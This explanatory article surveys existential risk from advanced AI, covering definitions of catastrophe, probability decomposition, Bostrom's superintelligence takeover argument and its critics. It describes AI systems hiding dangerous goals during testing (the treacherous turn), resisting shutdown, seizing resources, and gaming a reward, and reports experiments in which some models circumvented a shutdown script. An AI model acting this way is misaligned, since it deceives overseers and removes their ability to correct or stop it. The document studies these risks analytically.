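# Existential risk from advanced AI: catastrophe scenarios and ways of breaking them down

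## What an existential catastrophe is and what it means to decompose one

An existential catastrophe is an event or process that ends humanity or permanently and drastically reduces what it could become. People who study the subject usually list nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) among the possible causes. For AI to cause such a catastrophe, somebody has to build a dangerous system, the system or its users have to do serious harm, the people in charge have to fail to stop it, and the damage has to reach everyone and be permanent. Decomposing the risk means splitting the overall claim into smaller claims like these and stating how they relate, so that a reader who doubts the conclusion can identify which part they doubt.

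### Definitions

The usual definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and called those that are both global and terminal "existential". Their bad outcome would either annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

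That is a very high bar. A world war fought with conventional weapons falls below it, as does a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. Bostrom classes genocide as local, though it is terminal for the people it destroys. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, discusses these exclusions at length and adds mass enslavement and the great epidemics. The exclusions only limit what the word "existential" covers, and Bostrom himself calls the war and the empire extremely horrible.

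Eleven years later Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, reworded the definition so that the extinction has to be *premature* and the potential permanently lost has to be for *desirable* development. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that "premature" is needed because the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity whatever anyone does, and no decision depends on that. "Desirable" brings in a value judgement, so two people who agree on every fact about some future can still disagree on whether it is a catastrophe.

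The 2013 paper also lists four ways humanity could fail. The first is extinction, which the other three need not involve. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never comes near technological maturity, Bostrom's term for the greatest productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly achieve. In flawed realization, it reaches technological maturity, but in an irremediably bad form. In subsequent ruination, it reaches technological maturity with good prospects and then loses them. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) defines existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He counts three forms: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is intact but locked into a terrible form.

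Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life of any species. Greaves accepts that replacing *Homo sapiens* with another kind of being, including AI, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors had the properties that make human lives matter. On such definitions, machines could in principle replace every living person without an existential catastrophe. Many readers will want a definition that rules this out.

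### Three endpoints

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat the biological extinction of humans as existential because they assume that it would also end humanity's prospects. They distinguish three final outcomes, or endpoints, that an argument about risk might try to establish: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent human disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over the long-term future and any realistic means of regaining it.

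Extinction means that no human being remains alive. Bostrom's 2013 paper quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people with one that kills everybody. The first war would be the worst event in history, but it would not be extinction, because roughly 80 million people would survive at today's population. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between the first war and peace, since the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years and the survivors and their descendants might make use of that time.

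The second endpoint, permanent collapse, depends on whether survivors would rebuild. Greaves describes a nuclear war or a pandemic after which a much smaller humanity lives at subsistence level and advanced technology never re-emerges. Humanity has not gone extinct, but most of what its future could have held is lost. The difficulty is explaining why the technology would never re-emerge. In 2002 Bostrom suggested that recovery might fail because earlier generations had already burned or mined the coal, oil and ores that are easiest to reach. By 2013 he was arguing that, since one might expect people to rebuild eventually, anyone who proposes a permanent collapse needs to explain why they would not.

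For the third endpoint, suppose that governments and firms hand one decision after another to automated systems because the systems decide better, and that after some decades nobody can overrule or replace them. There has been no disaster or collapse, and the population may be large, healthy and rich. The subsistence farmers in Greaves's example, by contrast, are few and poor but still in charge of their own affairs.

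Disempowerment is the least settled of the three. It overlaps with Ord's dystopia but differs from it, because his locked-in world has little or no value, while people without influence could live quite well. Greaves includes a permanent worldwide dictatorship among her examples. Its rulers are human and have more influence than anyone before them, so whether humanity has lost its influence in that world depends on whom one counts. Sienicki and Sienicki admit that their notion of human agency leaves open who holds it.

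A single cause can also lead to different endpoints. Bostrom's 2002 list puts a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields that matter) under two headings. Under one it kills everybody, while under the other it takes over and carries out the faulty goals its makers gave it, so the world realises only a narrow part of what was possible.

It is hard to establish that any outcome short of extinction is permanent. Greaves illustrates this with a thought experiment she calls "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world, a resistance forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. Only the inner circle knows that powerful AI has made the regime impossible to remove. Intuitively, the catastrophe happened on the day of the takeover, but nearly everyone alive has good reason to think it did not. Sienicki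 and Sienicki also distinguish between what actually happens and what the evidence supports. They write that a low estimated chance of recovery does not make a collapse irreversible, and that a failure to recover by some date does not prove that it is irreversible.

### Scenarios, forecasts and probabilities

A scenario describes how one course of events could lead to an endpoint. It contains a pathway, which is a sequence of causes and effects whose steps can each be doubted separately. Someone who writes a scenario claims only that the events *could* happen, while a forecaster claims that they will, or that they will with some stated probability by some date. In this field, probability nearly always means what Bostrom means by it, the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would hold on the evidence available now.

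The first atomic bomb test shows how a scenario, a forecast and a risk differ. Some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, a scenario with a clear pathway from detonation to the end of life. Presumably nobody forecast this outcome, since the test went ahead. Physicists now know that it was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a real existential risk at the time because, given what people then knew, its probability was above zero.

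Someone can estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe without specifying how it would happen. Ord puts the risk over the next hundred years at one in ten from AI and one in six from all causes together. The review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports both figures and remarks that there is little hard evidence, so a more sceptical approach could turn one in six into one in 1,000. The two totals differ by a factor of more than 160. If each side offers only a total, they have little to argue about.

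A scenario with no probability attached can persuade people for bad reasons. Bostrom warns of a "good-story bias", in which dramatic scenarios seem familiar and therefore likely, while dull ones seem far-fetched, because people mostly encounter ideas about the future in films and novels. But adding vivid details to a scenario makes it less likely, since each of them also has to happen.

### Steps and routes

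Decomposition tries to connect the pathway to a catastrophe with its probability. Sienicki and Sienicki sketch a typical chain in which an AI-related hazard has real-world consequences, the consequences spread, attempts to intervene fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and then preservation or recovery fails as well. Each link needs its own argument, and good evidence for one link doesn't support the next. They decline to put figures on any of the links, so the figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

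When two steps must *both* happen, the rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and a 20% chance that such a catastrophe, if it happens, ends in an existential catastrophe. The probability of both is 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%. A longer chain works the same way, with each step's probability estimated assuming all the earlier steps have occurred. Ten steps at 90% each give a total probability of about 35%.

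The 2% covers only endpoints that come with a catastrophe, and a gradual loss of influence might not require one. If the chance of an endpoint in the 90% of cases without a catastrophe is 1%, that adds 0.9 percentage points and brings the total to 2.9%. Dropping this second branch without an argument would therefore leave out almost a third of the risk.

The calculation uses the probability of "B given A", not simply B, because A can change how likely B is. For example, a company might have two barriers, meaning things that can stop a pathway from reaching its next step: a monitor that should notice when an AI system misbehaves, and an emergency shutdown. Each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. But if both barriers run on the same network, a network fault can disable them together. If the shutdown fails in 80% of the cases where the monitor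 fails, the chance that both fail is 0.10 × 0.80, or 8%. That is eight times as high, even though each barrier still fails 10% of the time overall. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Dependence can also reduce the risk, since people who notice the first failure may become more alert and make the second less likely.

The second rule is for *alternative* routes, any one of which is enough. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 minus the chance that all of them fail:

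P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃).

If three independent routes to existential catastrophe each have a 5% probability, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A critic who shows that one route is impossible reduces that probability, but only to just under 10%.

Adding the three figures gives 15%, which is close enough here, but adding fails for larger numbers, since six routes at 20% each would total 120%. Bostrom's 2002 paper still recommends adding. His "direct" method assigns a probability to each way of failing and subtracts the sum from one. This is sound if each figure is the chance that this particular disaster is the one that causes the existential catastrophe, because then no two disasters can both count. He also rightly includes an entry for "something unforeseen" in each of his four categories, because a sum over known routes leaves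 out the unknown ones.

Shared causes also make this second rule inaccurate, but in the opposite direction. Suppose all three routes require somebody to build a certain kind of AI, which has a 10% chance of happening, and that once it exists each route independently has a 50% chance of succeeding. Each route alone still has a 5% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 0.10 × (1 − 0.5³), or a little under 9%, compared with 14% in the independent calculation. Assuming independence when causes are shared therefore understates the risk where several barriers must all fail and overstates it where any one of several routes is enough, so an analyst who assumes it everywhere can make both errors in one calculation. Most real cases mix the two patterns. Safety engineers analyze them with a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could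 cause it.

### Failures in machines and organisations

The steps in such a calculation are rarely purely technical. Suppose a delivery van fails to stop at a junction and hits the car in front. The brakes were worn because the firm had put off the service, which it did because December is its busiest month. The driver had reported a soft pedal on a form that nobody read, and he was hurrying because the firm pays by the parcel. "Brake failure" is accurate but explains little, because the van is part of a sociotechnical system, which means machines together with the people, firms, rules and incentives that build, run and supervise them.

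Ord opens his book with a case of this kind with existential stakes. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American warship dropped low-explosive depth charges as warning shots to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The submarine was built for the Arctic, and its ventilator had broken in tropical water. Temperatures on board ranged from 45°C to 60°C, carbon dioxide had built up, and men were fainting. The crew had no radio contact and did not know whether war had begun. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered them to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The rules required the consent of the political officer, who held the other half of the firing key, and he gave it. That would have been enough on any of the three other submarines in the group, but B-59 also needed the consent of the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who happened to be on board. He refused and talked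 the captain into surfacing.

The two halves of the key were two barriers to firing the torpedo. If the officers' decisions had been independent, the chance of both acting rashly would have been the two individual chances multiplied together, far smaller than either. But both officers sat in the same heat and knew equally little about what was happening above them, so the captain's order and the political officer's consent were hardly independent. Arkhipov was in the same heat and refused, which shows that a shared cause can change the odds without determining the outcome.

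Historians can reconstruct that afternoon, from the ventilator to the refusal, because the crew lived to describe it. There is no such record of an existential catastrophe from AI. We still have to determine, case by case, whether the risk can be broken down into failures like these, each of which an investigator could trace from cause to effect, or whether some of it would not fit into any list of failures.

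## Bostrom's scenario of a superintelligence that takes control

The best-known scenario of an existential catastrophe from AI comes from Bostrom. In it, one AI system becomes far more capable than the people who built it, gains so much power that nobody can stop it, and pursues a goal that has no place for humans. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) set out the argument about goals. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) added an account of how quickly such a system might develop and how it could come to dominate the world.

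### The argument in six steps

Bostrom spreads the argument over several chapters and never sets it out formally. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, rebuilt it premise by premise, with the conclusion that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an explosion in machine intelligence. Taken together, the paper and the book give an argument with six steps:

1. Orthogonality: more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.
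2. Instrumental convergence: whatever their final goals, most intelligent agents have reason to pursue certain intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.
3. Recursive self-improvement: once an AI is good enough at AI research, it improves itself, the improved version does better research, and the system soon becomes superintelligent.
4. Decisive strategic advantage: the first superintelligence gets so far ahead of everyone else that it could take complete control of the world.
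5. The treacherous turn: an AI with a goal its makers would reject behaves well while they can still stop it, and no longer than that.
6. Catastrophe: the AI uses the Earth's resources for its own goal, including the resources that people need to stay alive.

Orthogonality is a conceptual claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so observations of present-day AI could do little to confirm or refute it. Instrumental convergence is partly conceptual and partly a prediction. It follows from what goals are that staying in operation would help with most of them, but the claim that real systems will therefore try to stay in operation is a prediction about their behavior. Self-improvement, decisive strategic advantage and catastrophe are all predictions. The treacherous turn is a conditional claim that an AI has reason to hide its goal if its makers would reject that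 goal and the AI understands its situation. Whether any system will meet both conditions is an empirical question.

The list is missing a step after orthogonality, because the possibility of a dangerous goal doesn't mean that anyone will build an AI that has one. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that the thesis only concerns logical possibility. He supplies the missing step by predicting that it is "probably technically easier" to build a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi than one that cares about human welfare. This was a reasonable guess about AI whose goals programmers would write by hand. Companies now train AI on human writing and feedback, and it is much less clear which kind of goal is easier to produce that way.

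### Goals and means

Orthogonality depends on a narrow sense of "intelligence", by which Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. Many people first object that a truly intelligent being would realise that killing everybody is wrong. Bostrom answers with one of Parfit's characters, a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. One may well call this man irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Similarly, an AI could be excellent at achieving its goals yet fail to recognise moral reasons, even if such reasons exist and would motivate anyone who fully understood them.

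Instrumental convergence means that nearly any long-term goal gives an agent reason to pursue certain other goals. One is to avoid shutdown, which Bostrom calls self-preservation, because an agent that is still running next year can do more for its goal then. Bostrom names four others. The agent has reason to keep its final goal unchanged, since a future version with a different goal would stop working for the present one. It also has reason to become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources. An agent can have all these reasons without fearing death or being greedy. Bostrom remarks that most people in a modern society have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

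He also lists exceptions. An agent with good advisers may not need more intelligence of its own, and thinking has costs. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, digests part of its brain after it attaches itself permanently to a rock. More importantly for the scenario, he writes that the presence of rival superintelligences would complicate an agent's reasons in ways nobody fully understands, and that a latecomer may find that others have already taken all the resources. His argument for *unlimited* resource acquisition is about a superintelligence with no serious rivals. Whether such a superintelligence would ever exist depends largely on how fast it develops.

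### Takeoff

Bostrom calls the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff. *Superintelligence 6*, a post that summarises this part of the book for an online reading group, gives his three categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Governments could respond to a change that takes decades, but could do very little about one that finishes overnight. Bostrom considers a moderate or fast takeoff likely but doesn't exclude a slow one.

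He describes the speed of takeoff with a simple relation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort put into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The relation is true by definition, so using it to make predictions requires assumptions about how the two quantities will change.

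Suppose a system has reached level 100 on some scale of intelligence. It does all the research on itself, and its optimisation power equals its level. Recalcitrance starts at 10, so the system at first gains 100 ÷ 10, or 10 points a year. The table shows how long the system takes to double its level, depending on how recalcitrance changes.

| Each time the level doubles, recalcitrance | From 100 to 200 | From 200 to 400 | From 400 to 800 |
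|---|---|---|---|
| doubles | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| stays at 10 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| halves | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |

When recalcitrance rises in step with the system's level, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra effort, and the system keeps gaining 10 points a year. When recalcitrance stays the same, the level grows exponentially, at about 10% a year. When recalcitrance falls, the level doubles ever faster and in theory becomes infinite after ten years. Some resource would run out before then, but perhaps not before the system had far surpassed any human. The system does all its own research in every row, so self-improvement alone isn't enough for an explosion.

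Bostrom therefore has to argue that recalcitrance will be low, and he goes through the possible routes to greater intelligence. Better diet and public health bring steeply diminishing returns. Organisations are hard to improve too, since a vast amount of effort makes the world only a couple of percent more productive each year. AI might be easier to improve, because researchers might find one last missing insight when everything else is ready, or the system could quickly read everything on the internet, and its owners could buy it more hardware.

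One commenter on the reading group's post replied that developers would already have used any easy source of improvement on the way to human level. For example, a human-level AI that reads extremely fast should already have read most of the internet. Later practice supports this objection, because companies now train language models on a large part of the public internet from the start.

Bostrom expects optimisation power, the other half of the relation, to rise after AI reaches human level, first because investors become interested and later because the AI does more of the work. He uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google's search engine to illustrate how far away the crossover can be. If Google's employees spend only 0.5% of their working time searching, making search 10% faster saves them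 0.05% of their working time, and Google makes its next improvement only 1.0005 times as fast. Almost every useful tool has a feedback loop like this, but it is usually far too weak to notice.

According to the post, the argument for a rapid takeoff doesn't work as it stands. Its weakest assumption is that a lot of effort before the crossover will either cause explosive growth by itself or bring the crossover close. The post also looks at renewable energy. Rich countries greatly increased their spending on it after the oil crisis of 1979, but several measures of technical progress continued in nearly straight lines. This was a quick look at a single technology, as the author admits, and solar panels can't help improve themselves the way AI might. Still, it suggests that money and attention alone may not speed up progress very much.

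### From superintelligence to control

The speed of takeoff matters so much to Bostrom because a fast takeoff could turn a small lead into a decisive strategic advantage. A three-month lead over a rival project matters little if takeoff lasts thirty years. But if takeoff lasts a week, the leading project has a superintelligence before its rival has begun its own takeoff, and may be able to keep the rival from ever finishing.

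The economist Robin Hanson has disputed this for years, in a debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and later in a review of Bostrom's book. He doubts that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world. In Betz's reconstruction, the step also requires the superintelligence to have both the physical and the cognitive means to bring any resource on Earth, including humans, under its control. A very clever system that can't build or move anything would still have to work through people or machines, at least at first.

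Engineers would presumably test a system before giving it access to the world. In his account of the treacherous turn, Bostrom argues that good behaviour during these tests can't distinguish a friendly AI from an unfriendly one. Both have reason to behave well in a closed test environment so that they will be let out. Bostrom makes much the same point in the 2012 paper, with an AI that calculates decimals of pi. It cooperates with people for as long as cooperation yields more decimals, but its behaviour takes "a sinister turn" once it expects to get more by destroying them.

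A calculation with invented figures shows the limits of testing in this situation. Suppose engineers think there is an 80% chance that a new system is harmless, a 15% chance that it has a dangerous goal and doesn't hide it, and a 5% chance that it has a dangerous goal and hides it well. Harmless systems and hiding systems pass every test, while a dangerous system that doesn't hide its goal has a 50% chance of passing each one. After ten passes, the chance of an unhidden dangerous goal has fallen from 15% to about 0.02%, and the engineers can be 94% confident that the system is harmless. But the chance of a hidden dangerous goal has risen from 5% to nearly 6%, and more tests of this kind won't lower it.

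Someone who accepts this argument can't take an existing system's good behaviour as proof that it isn't already hiding its aims. However, deception takes skill, and a system that is only just becoming capable of it would probably do it badly. Engineers might catch weaker systems trying to deceive them, so the absence of such attempts would be some evidence of safety. Bostrom's scenario needs an AI that goes from no deception to perfect deception without a clumsy stage, or one whose clumsy attempts nobody notices.

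### Paperclips

Bostrom's most famous illustration is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose a manufacturer puts such a system in charge of a factory. The system is very good at planning, but that doesn't make it care about anything except paperclips. It works out that it would make fewer if somebody switched it off or changed its goal, and more if it had better software and more steel. It improves its software, becomes better at improving it, and is soon far ahead of every other AI and every government. Meanwhile it behaves as the manufacturer wants, because people could still stop it if it revealed its plans. Once nobody can stop it, it turns the Earth into paperclips and machines for making them. It isn't hostile to people, but it can use the atoms in their bodies and in the planet they live on.

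Bostrom argues that an AI could keep using more resources even if the manufacturer asked for only 32 paperclips instead of as many as possible. After making them, the AI could be 99.9% certain that all 32 meet the specification, and another inspection would raise this to 99.99%. The gain is tiny, but stopping would gain nothing, so the AI inspects them again and then builds more equipment for still better inspections.

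The example only works under a condition Bostrom himself states, that using more resources has no downside the AI cares about. If the AI gave even a little weight to the electricity it used, it would soon stop inspecting, because each inspection gains less than the one before. The example therefore assumes an agent with a single goal and no competing concerns.

Bostrom calls this kind of disaster infrastructure profusion, in which the AI puts nearly all available resources into infrastructure for its goal, at humanity's expense. *Superintelligence 12*, a later post for the same reading group, summarises the book's three "malignant" failure modes, of which this is one. Another is perverse instantiation, in which the AI does what its makers asked for in a way they never intended. If they ask it to make people smile, it might manipulate people's facial muscles directly instead of making them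 happy. The AI would know what its makers had meant, but its goal is to produce smiles. The third is mind crime, in which the AI simulates people in such detail that the simulations matter morally, and then destroys the simulations. It might do this to study human psychology, for instance.

The post describes malignant failures as those that involve human extinction and leave no second chance. One reader pointed out that mind crime doesn't fit this description, because actual humans would survive it and it could easily happen again.

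All of these failures require an AI that works extremely well. The post gives the example of a satellite navigation device, which will guide a driver smoothly to the wrong place if he types in the wrong address, but most likely won't work at all if its wires are connected wrongly. Every failure on Bostrom's list is like the wrong address, in that the AI competently pursues the wrong goal. One reader's longer list adds foolish instructions and goals that drift as the AI's code changes, which are also problems with the goal. Neither list includes a company that skips a test to meet a deadline, or a hospital that can't function when its computers are down. Critics who find the scenario too abstract object to this omission, while other researchers have kept the chain of steps and attached probabilities to it or redrawn it as a fault tree.

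### Resistance to shutdown

One objection to this scenario is that people could switch off an AI that misbehaves. The standard reply appeals to instrumental convergence, the idea that staying in operation helps with most goals, so most agents will resist being switched off. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this reply needs much stronger premises than its supporters usually give.

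One difficulty is that an agent can have several goals, and Bostrom's thesis covers only what is useful for a given goal, not what the agent will do all things considered. For example, an AI might aim both to finish a research project and to respect the wishes of the people it works for. Staying on would help with the project, but resisting shutdown would go against those people's wishes, so the AI's behaviour would depend on how much weight it gives to each goal.

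The reply also has to hold when an AI would cause an existential catastrophe by continuing to operate. A catastrophe would badly set back most goals that involve people. An AI that runs a chain of hotels, for example, needs guests. Anyone who concludes that an AI would resist shutdown even then must assume that it gives human welfare little or no weight, or that something else outweighs it.

A defender of Bostrom can accept both points. The paperclip maximiser has only one goal and gives human welfare no weight, and Bostrom thinks such agents are easier to build than decent ones. But the argument then depends mainly on which goals training actually produces. We can't learn that from the instrumental convergence thesis, which is about what is useful for a wide range of *possible* goals.

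Two mathematical results are meant to make the case that an AI would resist shutdown more rigorous. In one, Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if its shutdown button isn't pressed will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thorstad objects that the proof leaves out the request to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but drops it when he tells it to. An urgent request to stop also gives an AI reason to think that carrying on could be disastrous.

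That information only matters to an AI that cares about avoiding disasters, and whether it would care is again the point in dispute. Thornley himself argues that it would be hard to create agents that always do what we want. Thorstad replies that his dog doesn't always do what he wants either, but it won't eat him. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because people have bred dogs for thousands of years to live with humans, and nobody has comparable experience with AI.

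The other result comes from Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that training determines how an agent behaves only in the situations it has met, and that all reward functions consistent with its training are equally likely. Most of those functions will then favour something other than shutdown in a new situation where shutdown is one option among many. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible, because an AI that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one merely because no albino snake appeared in its training. He seems right that modern systems generalise far better than the assumption allows. But they still generalise imperfectly, and Thorstad grants that ordinary training may include too few shutdown requests and catastrophic risks.

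Experiments provide more direct evidence. The one Thorstad examines most closely comes from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would run a script that shuts it down. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the script between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown had priority over everything else. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

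Thorstad concludes that the problem lies largely with one model out of thirteen. That is true of the runs with an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, the three most capable models in the study nearly always resisted, which is worrying if capability keeps rising. But the researchers had given the models a task and no reason to stop, so the models may have just been finishing their work, and nothing important was at stake. The experiment shows that shutdown can fail because of an unclear instruction, but it provides very little evidence about what an AI would do if it understood that carrying on would kill people.

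Designers may also be able to remove the motive. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid where pressing a button makes the game longer. They rewarded the agents for collecting coins efficiently in the time available and for having no preference between long and short games. The agents learned both, so at least in a toy world, an agent can be competent without valuing its own continuation. Thorstad points out that such an agent will often choose a short game even when a longer one would give it many more coins. A company might be reluctant to accept this drawback if its competitors don't.

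### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Bostrom had no data on recursive self-improvement in 2014. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the data that now exist to estimate the strength of the feedback loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether AI progress would show "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers, the supply of chips and all other outside inputs stayed constant.

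The condition for it resembles the worked example above. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find better algorithms, but the next discovery may get harder to make. If a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the pace of further improvement by more than 1%, growth accelerates by itself. If the increase is less than 1%, growth gradually fades. In the table, the corresponding figures are 0% where recalcitrance doubles, exactly 1% where it is constant and 2% where it halves.

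Cunningham and colleagues quantify this by multiplying three quantities, whose product has to be greater than one. The first is the return on research. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled, which gives a return of about 1. The second is how much capability rises as algorithms improve, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They estimate this at about 6.5. The third is the extra research effort that each additional point of capability brings. Almost no data exist on it, but it has to be at least 15% per point for the product to exceed one, since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15.

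They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% a point. They base this on a survey in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which the company's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. They compare this with February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index than the model Anthropic released that month, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by the research organisation METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would be only about 4% a point.

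So the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, though an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have been worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. The authors think the return has been rising. They cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Both figures come from companies with an interest in impressive results, and neither measures the overall speed of research.

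The calculation also leaves out revenue. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data to improve the AI further. This revenue strengthens the loop, but it offers little support for a takeoff that lasts minutes or days, because building data centres takes time.

Cunningham and colleagues describe several ways an acceleration could stall. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, overall efficiency would only double. New algorithms may also be useful only on larger computers, so an AI that discovered many such algorithms overnight would have to wait for someone to build the hardware.

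Another possibility is that AI improves very rapidly at narrow tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster, and much more slowly at everything else. The authors think this is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. Such a system could transform AI research and mathematics without being much good at politics, warfare or running a factory. Bostrom's scenario requires broad progress, because a system can't gain a decisive strategic advantage just by being good at optimising code. But the authors say narrow progress could lead to broad progress, for instance if the system discovered a way for AI to learn new tasks from very few examples.

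A feedback loop can also run across several projects. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which several organisations share their improvements, and the field as a whole can become self-amplifying even though no single organisation is. In that case AI could advance explosively without any one system getting far ahead. A superintelligence would then have rivals, and Bostrom is least sure what it would do in that situation. In the same model, self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible, so people watching for warning signs could miss its start.

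## The objection that the scenario does not say how things fail

Bostrom describes in some detail what a superintelligence would achieve at each stage of his scenario, such as escaping its test environment, acquiring resources and overpowering governments, but he says much less about how it would do these things. Critics often call this too abstract, but they mean different things by it. Some complain that nobody can test the claim without a mechanism. Others object that the AI seems to have no owners, suppliers or regulators, that nobody can tell where to intervene, or that the people in the story hardly react. An answer to one of these objections may not address the others.

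### Can anyone test the claim?

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They conclude that nobody can prove or disprove the futures in these papers, and that readers can only judge how plausible they are. They are especially suspicious of precise figures, which they think give the papers more authority than the evidence supports. One paper in their sample gives a 5% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks, will arrive within a few years. Another suggests that a certain kind of AI system could cut the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05%.

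El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, instead checks the scenario against the record of 2023 to 2025. He traces the argument to the mathematician I. J. Good, who described an intelligence explosion in 1965. El Louadi writes that sixty years later no AI had shown sustained self-improvement, and that human researchers had made every major advance in the design of AI models.

These two criticisms conflict, because if nobody can test the scenario, the record of 2023 to 2025 can't count against it. El Louadi is closer to the truth, at least about self-improvement, because researchers can try to measure the strength of that feedback loop. The later steps are much harder to test. An experiment to find out whether a superintelligence could overpower every government would require building one, and if the answer were yes, it would come too late to be useful.

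El Louadi's evidence is weaker than his conclusion. He points out that annual spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit. He also presents a graph on which AI progress follows a smooth line with no sudden acceleration. He calculated that line from the growth in computing power and a standard formula linking computing power to performance, so it would have been smooth however the models had actually performed.

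Sixty years without an intelligence explosion is some evidence that one isn't about to happen. But for most of that time no computer could do any AI research, so those years hardly count as failed attempts. El Louadi's record also ends in November 2025, and 2026 estimates by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

### The companies and power stations around the AI

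Bareis and colleagues also searched the 81 papers for discussion of the material, institutional and economic conditions for an AI that escapes control, and found almost none. In most of the papers, AI is an autonomous agent whose abilities simply keep growing. None starts from the struggle over chip supplies, the possibility of a financial bubble or the small number of companies that own the infrastructure. One exception is a paper by Leggett, who compares an uncontrollable AI to the corporate market, which already manipulates people to earn a return on capital.

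The finding may reflect where people publish. Bareis and colleagues searched two databases of academic journals in September 2024 and acknowledge that much of the debate takes place in books, blogs and commentaries.

Milton Mueller, who studies information policy at Georgia Tech, makes a similar complaint in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. According to Georgia Tech's account of his argument, an AI that wanted to escape human control would need robots to carry out its commands, a source of power and the infrastructure to maintain itself, none of which a data centre alone provides. Mueller also denies that there is a single AI for society to control. For example, copyright law applies to the collection of training data, while drug regulators and doctors can oversee AI in medicine.

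One of Mueller's examples is a boat-racing video game in which an AI found that it could score more points by circling the course than by racing the other boats. He considers this a fault in the scoring, which programmers can correct. He is right about the boat, because anyone watching the screen could see the problem. But the example doesn't address Bostrom's concern, since Bostrom worries about a system that hides the fault until nobody can correct it.

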